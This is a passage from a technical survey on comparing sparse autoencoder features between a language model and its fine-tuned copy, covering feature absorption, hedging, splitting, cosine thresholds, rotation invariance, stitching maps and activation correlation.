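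To test a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect each letter, and used it as a standard for where a "starts with S" latent should fire. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 tracked "starts with S" quite well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81) but did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

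Switching off latent 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from it. So the model represented and used the first letter of "short", although anyone reading only latent 6510 would have concluded that it didn't.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with both width and sparsity. The measured rate is probably too low, because their measure counts a case only when the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to a later token.

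### When a narrow dictionary blends features

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes what *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The paper showed that when a dictionary has a latent for only one of two correlated features, that latent picks up part of the other. This happens because the reconstruction error weights large misses heavily, so getting both features somewhat wrong can produce a lower error than getting one right and ignoring the other.

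The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Take two perpendicular features of strength 1, where $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$, and a single latent that reads and writes one direction at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$. If $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $p_1$ and with $f_2$ with probability $p_{12}$, minimising the error means maximising

$$p_1\cos^2\theta + p_{12}(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}.$$

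With $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_{12} = 0.05$, the angle is about 13 degrees and the latent contains 0.24 units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$. In the experiment with these probabilities, the trained latent contained about a quarter of a unit. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of $f_2$.

The angle depends only on frequencies. Suppose $f_1$ stays equally common but $f_2$ now accompanies it 40% of the time instead of 20%. The angle doubles to about 27 degrees, so the latent writes a different direction even though neither feature's direction has changed. The cosine between the latent's old and new directions would still be 0.97, well above the usual thresholds for a match, but someone measuring small drifts in direction could mistake this shift for a change in the model.

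No list of a language model's true features exists to compare with, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging by adding latents to a trained SAE. They trained the original and extended versions on the same further text, then measured how far the old latents' directions had moved along those of the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536. Adding just one latent can alter the meaning of others. In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most tracked "rel", the attribute used in such links.

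Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing width and force the narrow inner ones to reconstruct the input on their own. This reduces absorption and also makes the inner dictionaries hedge more. Giving them less weight in training improved several benchmark scores, but absorption and hedging both remained.

### Equal settings on two models

A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy would normally train both dictionaries with the same width and sparsity setting. The dictionaries may still differ in granularity, because training uses latents where they reduce the loss most, which depends on the activations and the text. If the copy's dictionary trains on more financial text, it may split "accountant" into several latents while the base model's dictionary uses only one.

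The sparsity setting can also mean different things in the two models. An SAE with an L1 penalty minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j.$$

If fine-tuning made every activation 1.2 times larger, the squared reconstruction error in the SAE's loss would grow by a factor of 1.44 but the L1 sparsity penalty by only 1.2, so the same $\lambda$ would have the effect of one about 17% smaller. Rescaling the activations to a common size before training prevents this. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents, but 64 may be enough for one model and too few for another that combines more features on each token.

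Different granularity could produce several false reports about the accountant feature:

- The base model's "accountant" latent seems to vanish because the copy's dictionary has split it into latents for job adverts, tax documents and ordinary prose, none of which resembles the original closely enough to match (splitting also lowers the similarity of their activations).
- An "accountant" latent seems to be new because the base model's dictionary covers the word with a general "occupation" latent, and the copy's dictionary has a specific latent that has absorbed the general one. In the graph, the "occupation" node disappears from this prompt and its outgoing edges now leave from "accountant", as if fine-tuning had rewired the circuit.

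These examples are inferences. Experiments have shown splitting, absorption and hedging in dictionaries of a single model, and the role of feature frequencies in artificial data. For two models, the nearest evidence is from Bricken and colleagues, who trained dictionaries with identical settings on two one-layer transformers that differed in their random seeds. The median latent in one had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other. They suggest that the poor matches may come from different splittings or from real differences between the models, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. None of these studies measured how often fine-tuning changes a dictionary's granularity. However, splitting, absorption and hedging result from the training objective and the data, so there is little reason to expect dictionaries of fine-tuned models to avoid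 them.

### Checking whether a claim depends on width

The simplest check is to train dictionaries at several widths for both models and see whether the claim holds at each. Suppose the fine-tuned copy has an "accountant" latent at widths of 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000, and the base model has one only at 65,000. Then fine-tuning did not create the feature. The results support only the weaker claim that the latent appears at a smaller width in the copy, perhaps because the feature is more common or more strongly active there.

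Changing only the width of an SAE can change which features it learns, even when the model stays the same. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained SAEs of three widths on every layer of a six-layer transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. The table gives the share of latents in the narrower SAEs that had a counterpart in a wider one with a decoder cosine above 0.9.

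| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 latents | 2,048 to 8,192 latents | 4,096 to 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 71.8% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 49.2% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 38.4% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 27.3% | 60.7% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 26.7% | 52.8% |

Varadi and colleagues emphasise that the early layers are stable, which fits layer 1 well but not layer 0. In the last layer, almost three quarters of the narrowest SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the widest. Many still had a looser match, as the average best cosine in that layer was 0.77, compared with about 0.16 for random directions. Varadi and colleagues consider this consistent with splitting but did not test that explanation. They also did not compare SAEs of the same width, so some of the loss may be ordinary disagreement between training runs.

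To test for splitting, a researcher looks for a group of latents that together replace the missing one. When the two models are close enough to share directions, the researcher can link similar latents and swap whole groups, as Leask and colleagues did. For a concept with labelled examples, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best latent, then the best two, and so on. On one SAE, the score for "starts with L" jumped when they added a second latent, because one latent covered uppercase L and the other lowercase.

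Cosine similarity is a poor guide to absorption: latent 1085, at 0.12, would have fallen below any reasonable threshold. It is better to collect the inputs on which one model's latent fires but its supposed counterpart doesn't, and see which latents fire there instead. Suvorikova and colleagues propose a more systematic method, which distributes each latent's average squared activation over the latents of the other dictionary, favouring those that fire on the same inputs. In their idealised cases, a split latent's total is divided among its parts, and the absorbed portion of a general latent's total goes to the specific latent. On a small model trained on children's stories, 98.75% of the total for a latent for words like "mom" and "dad" went to one latent in another seed's dictionary, but this made up only 55% of the amount assigned to that latent. In a full dictionary, each latent's shares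 also depend on how the others are matched, so they can suggest a group of corresponding latents but don't prove that the group has the same function.

A large enough group of latents can approximate almost any single latent. The group should therefore be small, and the researcher should choose it on one set of texts and test it on another. It also helps to measure how well groups of the same size approximate latents when both dictionaries come from the base model.

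A report that a feature is new should state the widths and sparsity levels tried for each model, along with the best single match and the best matching group of features at each setting. If a counterpart appears at some setting, the claim is about how finely the dictionaries divide features. If none appears, the claim that the feature is new is stronger but still unproven, because even very wide dictionaries miss features. A probe trained directly on the base model's activations can test for "accountant" without relying on a dictionary, although it may detect information the model never uses.

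## Matching features by the direction they write

Almost every share of recurring latents quoted so far comes from comparing the directions that latents write. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that this comparison needs only the dictionaries' weights, with no activations to record and no interventions to run. Without activations, though, it can't show whether two latents fire on the same tokens. It is weaker still between two models, because it assumes that both use the same axes.

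### From two dictionaries to a list of pairs

Suppose dictionary $A$ describes the base model and dictionary $B$ the fine-tuned copy, each with $F$ latents that write into a space of $d$ dimensions. The researcher first scales every direction to length one and rescales the activations to compensate, so the reconstructions stay the same. The cosine between two directions is then just their dot product:

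$$S_{ij} = d_i^{A}\cdot d_j^{B}.$$

With 16,384 latents in each dictionary, the matrix $S$ has about 268 million entries and takes up about 1 gigabyte. With 131,072 latents in each, it takes up about 69 gigabytes.

The simplest rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour, the latent $j$ with the largest $S_{ij}$. A program can find these a few rows at a time and never needs the whole matrix. One-to-one matching instead looks for the pairing $\pi$ that uses every latent exactly once and has the largest total:

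$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i} S_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

There are $F!$ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows no faster than $F^3$. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) matched two dictionaries of 6,144 latents in about 1.7 seconds on an Apple M4 processor. If the time grew with the cube of the dictionary size, matching dictionaries of 131,072 latents would take more than four hours.

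The rules can disagree about individual latents. Take two latents from each dictionary, with these invented cosines:

| | Latent 1 in the copy | Latent 2 in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Accountant" in the base model | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| "Auditor" in the base model | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The nearest neighbour of both "accountant" and "auditor" is latent 1. One-to-one matching pairs "accountant" with latent 2, its second choice, because this gives a higher total cosine (0.80 + 0.85) than the alternative (0.90 + 0.30). A greedy version, which takes the highest remaining cosine each time, pairs "accountant" with latent 1 and leaves "auditor" with latent 2, a poor match at 0.30. A mutual rule, which accepts a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour, leaves "auditor" with no partner. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares language models with copies that have some of their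 weights removed, uses the mutual rule as its main measure because it is the strictest.

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching seems to matter little for the overall share of latents matched. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules' matches overlapped by 97.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the two rules gave the same cosine for the vast majority of latents. But both studies used equally wide dictionaries of a single model. If the copy's dictionary splits "accountant" into three latents, one-to-one matching can match only one of them to the base model's "accountant" latent, so the other two may look new. It is worth checking a latent's nearest neighbour before calling it new, whichever rule produced the overall share.

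### Matching without data

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treated the matching of SAE latents as this kind of assignment problem, following earlier work that aligned the neurons of separately trained networks. They matched latents between layers of Gemma 2 without running any text through the model. Their method minimises the squared distance between paired directions. For directions of length one this is the same as maximising the total cosine, since

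$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v).$$

Their SAEs learn a firing threshold for each latent. They multiplied each direction by its latent's threshold instead of keeping its length at one, and divided the encoder weights by the same threshold, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. A latent with a high threshold then has a long direction, so the distance reflects how strongly latents fire as well as which way they point. This improved the matches, judging by how often a language model rated the descriptions of two matched latents as the same. The language model rated almost none the same in the first layers, and the number began to rise only after the tenth layer. Matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well as matching on both sets, but matching on encoder weights alone worked poorly.

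These are the Gemma Scope SAEs, whose shared seed may have made the results look better than they otherwise would. The method can also be applied to checkpoints, including the chaining of matches. If latent 5 at one checkpoint matches latent 80 at the next, which matches latent 12 at the one after, then 5 corresponds to 12. Balagansky and colleagues expected such chains to get worse with distance. If a tenth of the remaining latents lost their match at each step, only about 35% would still be matched after ten steps.

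### What a threshold of 0.7 means

Every latent has a nearest neighbour, even if the match is poor, so researchers need a threshold for which pairs count as matches. Most studies use 0.7, largely because earlier studies did. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from Leask and colleagues, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* took it from Gerasimov and colleagues.

A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a match. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so if both directions have length one, the second consists of 0.70 units along the first and 0.71 units perpendicular to it. Two latents can therefore count as a match even though the part of one's direction that is absent from the other is slightly larger than the part they share.

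The best threshold depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best for spotting redundant latents on Gemma 2 2B. Li found that a decoder threshold of 0.96, together with a cosine of at least 0.71 between the encoder directions, best predicted whether removing a latent and removing its match would change an image model's output in nearly the same way. Calling two circuit nodes "the same feature" requires something closer to Li's standard, because nodes that write rather different vectors will have different edges.

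Raising the threshold has a cost too, because absorption moves directions. Suvorikova and colleagues work out a simple case with a general and a specific feature that write perpendicular directions. Wherever the specific feature is present, the general one is $c$ times as strong. If one dictionary has absorption and the other doesn't, their specific latents differ by $c$ units of the general direction, and the cosine between them is

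$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

With equal strengths ($c = 1$) this is 0.707, which just passes. With $c = 1.1$ it is 0.67, which fails, although both latents fire on exactly the same inputs. At a threshold of 0.96, $c$ could be at most about 0.29.

The share above 0.7 also doesn't mean the same thing for every model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) used one-to-one matching and this threshold on pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. With the same training text, the share ranged from 11% on Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on Llama 3.2 1B. When the threshold is uncertain, the simplest remedy is to report results at several thresholds. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for four types of SAE. The shares changed with the threshold, but the types stayed in the same order.

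### How high a cosine chance can produce

The formula used earlier for the best cosine among random directions comes from a short calculation. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ random directions, one would expect about one to pass $t$ when

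$$F e^{-dt^2/2} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this is about 0.16. The estimate is a little high because it simplifies the tail of the normal distribution, and a closer calculation gives about 0.14. Liu derived a more exact version that agreed with measurements to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

Two SAE dictionaries can have similar directions even when neither has learned anything about individual features. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE has to place its latents where the variation is, so both dictionaries will be concentrated in the same region. If that region had only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.16. An average best cosine of 0.45 would then be almost no evidence that the dictionaries had found the same features.

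Li's study of image models controls for this by training an SAE on random vectors instead of real activations. The vectors come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they vary by the same amount along every direction. An SAE trained this way learns the overall shape of the data, but has no sparse features to learn from. Li used these SAEs to judge the effects of latents, but they would work equally well for cosines. In another control, Li froze an SAE's decoder directions at their random initial values and trained only the rest, to test how much a learned encoder can achieve alone.

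The control also has to use the same measure as the result. Chance cosines on random directions are lower for one-to-one matching than for nearest-neighbour matching, because two latents cannot share a match and some are therefore not paired with their nearest neighbour. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every score with the same score computed on random dictionaries. It also warns that results from different pairs are not independent, since five dictionaries give ten pairs and each dictionary appears in four of them.

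A comparison between models then has a floor and a ceiling, and its score would mean little without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average best cosine is 0.25 against the covariance control, 0.70 between two dictionaries of the base model, and 0.60 between the base model's dictionary and the copy's. The copy's dictionary then keeps (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 78%, of the above-floor agreement that remains when only the dictionary is retrained.

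### The same model in different axes

Two models can have the same features and still get a low score. Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions, and the "accountant" latent writes the direction (1, 0). A later neuron reads the stream with weights (1, 0), so when the activation is (3, 1) it receives 3. If we rotate every vector by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$, the activation becomes (−1, 3) and the neuron's weights become (0, 1), so the neuron still receives 3. But the "accountant" latent now writes (0, 1), and its cosine with the original direction is 0.

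The same trick works on a whole transformer. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or angles, so $Q^\top Q = I$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for a block $W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)$. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}Q^\top$ and $W_{out}$ with $QW_{out}$, and the block's output becomes

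$$QW_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x),$$

which is the old output, rotated. Attention layers work the same way. Since all the layers add to one residual stream, they must share one $Q$, and so must the embeddings at the start and the output weights at the end, as *ARO* (2026) stresses. The output weights undo the rotation, and the predictions are identical.

Replacing each $d_j$ with $Qd_j$ and leaving every activation $h_j$ unchanged turns any dictionary of the original model into an equally good dictionary of the rotated one. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and a randomly rotated version of itself is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, and the best match anywhere in the other dictionary falls to about the chance level. A researcher who relied on cosines would conclude that every feature had been replaced, even though the two models give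 exactly the same answers.

Whether the rotation leaves the model's output exactly unchanged depends on the normalisation layers. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. It usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. These factors are tied to the axes, so one first has to move them into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as a linear centring step followed by RMSNorm. Once the centring has also been moved into the neighbouring weights, any rotation leaves the output unchanged.

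This happens in practice. QuaRot rotates language models so that they still work when stored at four-bit precision, and a direct comparison between an ordinary model and its rotated copy could fail for this reason. Dictionaries trained on the neurons inside an MLP avoid this problem because the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so a general rotation of the neurons would change the function the model computes.

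### When two models share their axes

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's axes and is unlikely to move far from them. Rotating the whole model doesn't change its loss, so the loss has no slope in that direction, and plain gradient descent won't push the weights that way. However, common optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, which could cause some drift, and individual features have more time to move in a long training run. It is therefore worth checking whether the axes still match, which doesn't require a dictionary.

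One option is to compare neurons, which keep the same indices after fine-tuning. The researcher can take the cosine between the directions that neuron 500 in the third MLP writes in the base and fine-tuned models, then repeat this for every neuron. If nearly all the cosines are close to 1, the axes have barely changed.

Another is to run both models on the same texts and look for a rotation that would improve the agreement. Subtract each model's average activation and store the results as the columns of $A_0$ for the base model and $A_1$ for the copy. The best rotation minimises $\lVert QA_0 - A_1\rVert^2$, and it has a closed form:

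$$Q^* = UV^\top, \qquad\text{where}\qquad A_1A_0^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

is the singular value decomposition. If, on new texts, $Q^*$ predicts the copy's activations hardly better than no rotation at all, the two models share their axes.

Both checks are averages, and the feature under study may be an exception. For "accountant", the researcher can take each model's average activation on texts about accountants, subtract its average on similar texts about other jobs, and compare the two differences. If they point the same way but the dictionaries' "accountant" latents do not, the mismatch more likely comes from one of the dictionaries than from the models.

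### Fitting a map between two models

When two models have different axes or widths, one can first learn a map from one residual stream to the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of models from the same family. They fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) in each direction, so that an activation $h_A$ in the smaller model becomes $h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$ in the larger one. They trained the maps to reproduce the other model's activation on the same token and to recover the original activation after a round trip.

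The maps can transfer an entire SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. One map takes the larger model's activation down to the smaller model's space, where the SAE processes it, and the other takes the SAE's output back up. A latent that wrote $d$ in the smaller model therefore writes $dP_\uparrow$ in the larger one. The researcher can compare this direction in the usual way with those of the latents in a dictionary trained on the larger model.

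To test how much the maps preserve, Chen and colleagues ran the first layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other, and ran its remaining layers. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for small alone and 2.77 for medium alone. Going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The transferred SAEs were also well short of good dictionaries, leaving as much as 42% of the variance unexplained in the larger Gemma model. One reason is that their directions can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. In Gemma 2 9B, that is at most 2,304 of 3,584 dimensions, so the transferred SAEs cannot capture what the model represents in the rest.

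Even so, much of the structure carries over. Starting from transferred SAEs cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M by 30% to 50%. Their directions also moved less during training than those of randomly initialised SAEs. Starting from a transferred SAE therefore causes the same problem for matching as sharing a seed.

How reliably a latent transfers depends on its type. For the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure and different content. They called latents that kept firing, such as one for the last comma in a list, structural and the rest semantic. They then correlated each latent's approximate contribution to the next-token prediction in the two models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. "Accountant" would be semantic,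 so a map that is good overall is only weak evidence that this feature was translated correctly. One possible reason for a bad translation is that the squared error used to fit the map depends mostly on common, strong directions, so a rare feature has hardly any influence on the map.

A map can also make dissimilar directions look similar. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a map that triples the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8 and pass the usual threshold. Restricting the map to rotations prevents this, but a rotation fits worse and works only between streams of equal width. With an unrestricted map, the chance level must be recalculated by sending random directions through the same map before taking their best cosines.

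These maps all assume that the two models represent mostly the same things and that a linear function can translate between them. Chen and colleagues tested these assumptions only within families that share a tokeniser, on general internet text. They did not test chat-formatted text, which matters if one of the models is a chat model.

For a base model and its fine-tuned copy, using a map may be worse than comparing directions without one. Suppose fine-tuning rotated the "accountant" direction and every direction near it by 30 degrees. The map would undo the rotation, so the cosine would be near 1, hiding the change the researcher wanted to find. When the models already share their axes, the plain cosines should come first, with the mapped ones alongside to show how much of the difference is a general shift.

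## Matching features by when they are active

Rotating a model's residual stream changes the directions its latents write, but each latent still fires on the same tokens with the same strength, so researchers can compare latents by their activity without common axes. Both models read the same texts, and each latent's activations are recorded as a list with one number per token, in the same token order for both models. Researchers can compare these lists even if the models have different widths, and without first fitting a map between the models.

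### Two scores for shared activity

Let $h_j$ be the activation of a latent in the base model's dictionary and $h_k$ that of a latent in the copy's. Their correlation is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb E[(h_j-\mu_j)(h_k-\mu_k)]}{\sigma_j\sigma_k},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over the tokens, $\mu$ is a latent's mean activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The uncentred similarity doesn't subtract the means:

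$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}.$$

This is the cosine between the two lists. It runs from 0 to 1, because activations are never negative.

Uncentred similarity and correlation are almost equal for rare latents but can differ a lot for common ones. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire at strength 1 on a random half of the tokens. Both fire on a quarter of the tokens, so their uncentred similarity is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, while their correlation is 0. If each fires on one token in a thousand, the uncentred similarity is 0.001. Suvorikova and colleagues computed both scores for small dictionaries in which a quarter of the latents are active on each token. Latents paired one to one had an average uncentred similarity of 0.57 and an average correlation of 0.48.

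Both scores ignore scale. If the copy's "accountant" latent fires on the same tokens as the base model's but twice as strongly, both scores are still 1. They can therefore be used when the two dictionaries follow different conventions for the length of a direction, but a researcher who cares about edges has to compare activation strengths separately.

### From neurons to latents

The method is older than sparse autoencoders. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and correlated every unit of one network with every unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, each unit's best correlation ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so only some units had a close counterpart.

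Li and colleagues also compared nearest-neighbour with one-to-one matching. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggested that one network might cover a region, such as human faces, with six units and the other with five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. When they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

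Bricken and colleagues later applied the same idea to the latents of two one-layer transformers. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied it across architectures, comparing Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, Wang, Ge and colleagues found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent, in any layer, across a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a Pythia trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia.

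| What differs from the original Pythia and its SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs' seed | 0.81 |
| The model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the score by 0.19, about three quarters of the 0.26 by which the Mamba comparison falls short of 1. The search over Mamba covered twice as many layers, which may have raised its score slightly.

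The average combines simple and complex latents, which score differently. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens. Pairs of more complex latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents clearly responded to the same theme, and they differed in which examples activated them most. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a difference for a complex latent. It is more informative to compare each latent's score with the score it gets when only the dictionary is retrained.

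Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, first paired the latents whose activations were most correlated across two models. They then compared how the paired latents' directions were arranged in each model, using similarity measures that ignore rotation. For one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, one such measure gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

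This result covers only the pairs that survived filtering, typically about 20%. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, required the two latents to share at least one of their top five tokens, and dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. Even pairs with similar activity didn't always have similar geometry. A set of pairs with an average activity correlation around 0.6 could score as low as 0.03 on the same geometric measure.

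### Rare latents and the choice of text

Lan and colleagues used 10,000 to 30,000 tokens for their main comparisons. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times on average in the largest sample, and sometimes not at all.

When a latent fires only a few times, it can get a high similarity score by accident. Suppose the base model's "accountant" latent fires exactly once in the sample. If the copy's dictionary keeps 64 latents active per token, all 64 that are active on that token are candidates. A candidate that fires equally strongly on $n$ tokens, including this one, has an uncentred similarity of $1/\sqrt n$. One that fires nowhere else scores a perfect 1, and one that fires on a single other token scores 0.71, which would pass the usual threshold. The best match is therefore the candidate that fires on the fewest tokens.

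In a million tokens, the number Wang and colleagues used, the same latent would fire about 100 times. If that is still too few, the researcher can add texts on the latent's subject, such as financial documents. Choosing the match on one half of the texts and scoring it on the other also helps, because a match that arose by chance will usually score badly on new text.

Confidence intervals can be unreliable when the documents that most affect a result are rare. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a collection in which one document in 200 had a large effect on the result. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and the confidence intervals for all 145 missed the true values. Overall, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in only 27.5% of samples. This rose to 93.5% when each sample had 4,096 documents.

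The choice of texts matters even when every latent fires often. Suppose a latent in the base model fires on "bank" only in the financial sense, while a latent in the fine-tuned copy fires on the word in any sense. The two would look identical on company reports, but only the second would fire on "bank" in texts about rivers. Texts that resemble the fine-tuning data are the best place to look for changes, but a match based only on them may not hold elsewhere. The sample should therefore include both these and other texts, with a separate score for each.

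### When the tokens don't line up

Comparing activations token by token requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. If one model's tokeniser keeps "accountant" whole and the other's splits it into "account" and "ant", the two lists of activations have different lengths. Lan and colleagues compared only models that share a tokeniser for this reason. One workaround is to compare each latent's highest activation in each word, although this loses any differences in activation within a word. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its base model's tokeniser, so the problem mostly affects comparisons between model families.

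Matching features can fire at different positions even when both models use the same tokeniser. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position later, which they did not see in transformers. This may not affect their similarity scores, because they trained their SAEs on the residual stream rather than on this state. But if one model's latent fires on "accountant" and its counterpart always fires on the next word, their similarity may be zero. Shifting one latent's activations by a token or two and scoring the pair again would reveal the match.

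### Different latents that fire together

Matching latents by when they are active can pair latents that do different things. A latent that detects a full stop and one that promotes a capital letter at the start of the next word may fire on nearly the same tokens. However, they write different directions and would have different outgoing edges in an attribution graph.

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that direction and activity can disagree completely. In the first, the model's activation is always $zg$, a fixed direction $g$ with a varying strength $z$. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2, and both write $g$. Together they reconstruct the activation exactly. Their directions have a cosine of 1, but they never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity is 0. In the second construction, the activation is $z(g_1+g_2)$,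 with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Both latents fire with strength $z$, one writing $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, so their directions have a cosine of 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

The constructions work even if the two dictionaries are identical copies. The first latent of one should then match the first latent of the other, but comparing directions can't distinguish that match from the second latent in the first construction, and comparing activations can't in the second. Requiring a pair to agree on both direction and activations avoids these errors, provided the two models share their axes.

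### Splits and real changes

Requiring high activation similarity causes the opposite error when a latent splits. Suppose a latent in dictionary $A$ fires with strength $z$, and dictionary $B$ divides its tokens among several latents that write the same direction. Part $i$ fires with strength $z$ on its own tokens and is silent on the rest. Let $m = \mathbb E[z^2]$ be the whole latent's energy (its average squared activation) and $m_i$ the energy of part $i$. The product of the two activations is $z^2$ on that part's tokens and zero elsewhere, so

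$$\rho = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}.$$

If a feature splits into four parts of equal energy, each part has a similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the original. None passes a threshold of 0.7, although all four write in the same direction as the original and their sum reproduces it exactly. A part needs at least 49% of the energy to pass, so at most two parts of any split can pass.

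A real change can give the same number. Suppose the base model's "accountant" latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens of the sample, all of them the word itself. In the copy, the feature has come to respond to descriptions of the job as well, and its latent fires at strength 1 on the same 100 tokens and 300 others. The similarity is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100\times 400}} = 0.5.$$

As with absorption, we can tell the two cases apart by checking which of the base model's latents fire on the other 300 tokens. If three more latents fire there and write the same direction, the base model already had the broad feature and its dictionary had split it. If none do, a real change is more likely.

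Worse, a wrong match may score higher than the right one. Suppose another latent in the copy promotes the word "firm" after "accountant", and fires at strength 1 on 64 of the original 100 tokens and nowhere else. Its similarity is 64 / √(100 × 64) = 0.8, higher than the true counterpart's 0.5. The researcher would then report that the "accountant" latent had become narrower, when it had become broader.

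Choosing partners by activity favours latents whose activity didn't change, so a study that then measures the change in activity over the chosen pairs will underestimate it. If the models share their axes, researchers do better to choose partners by direction and measure activity afterwards. Otherwise, they can choose partners on texts where fine-tuning barely changed the model's predictions, then measure the change in activity on texts where the predictions changed more.

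### Dividing one latent among several

The method of Suvorikova and colleagues mentioned earlier, which divides a latent among several partners, is a form of optimal transport: it moves quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's energy:

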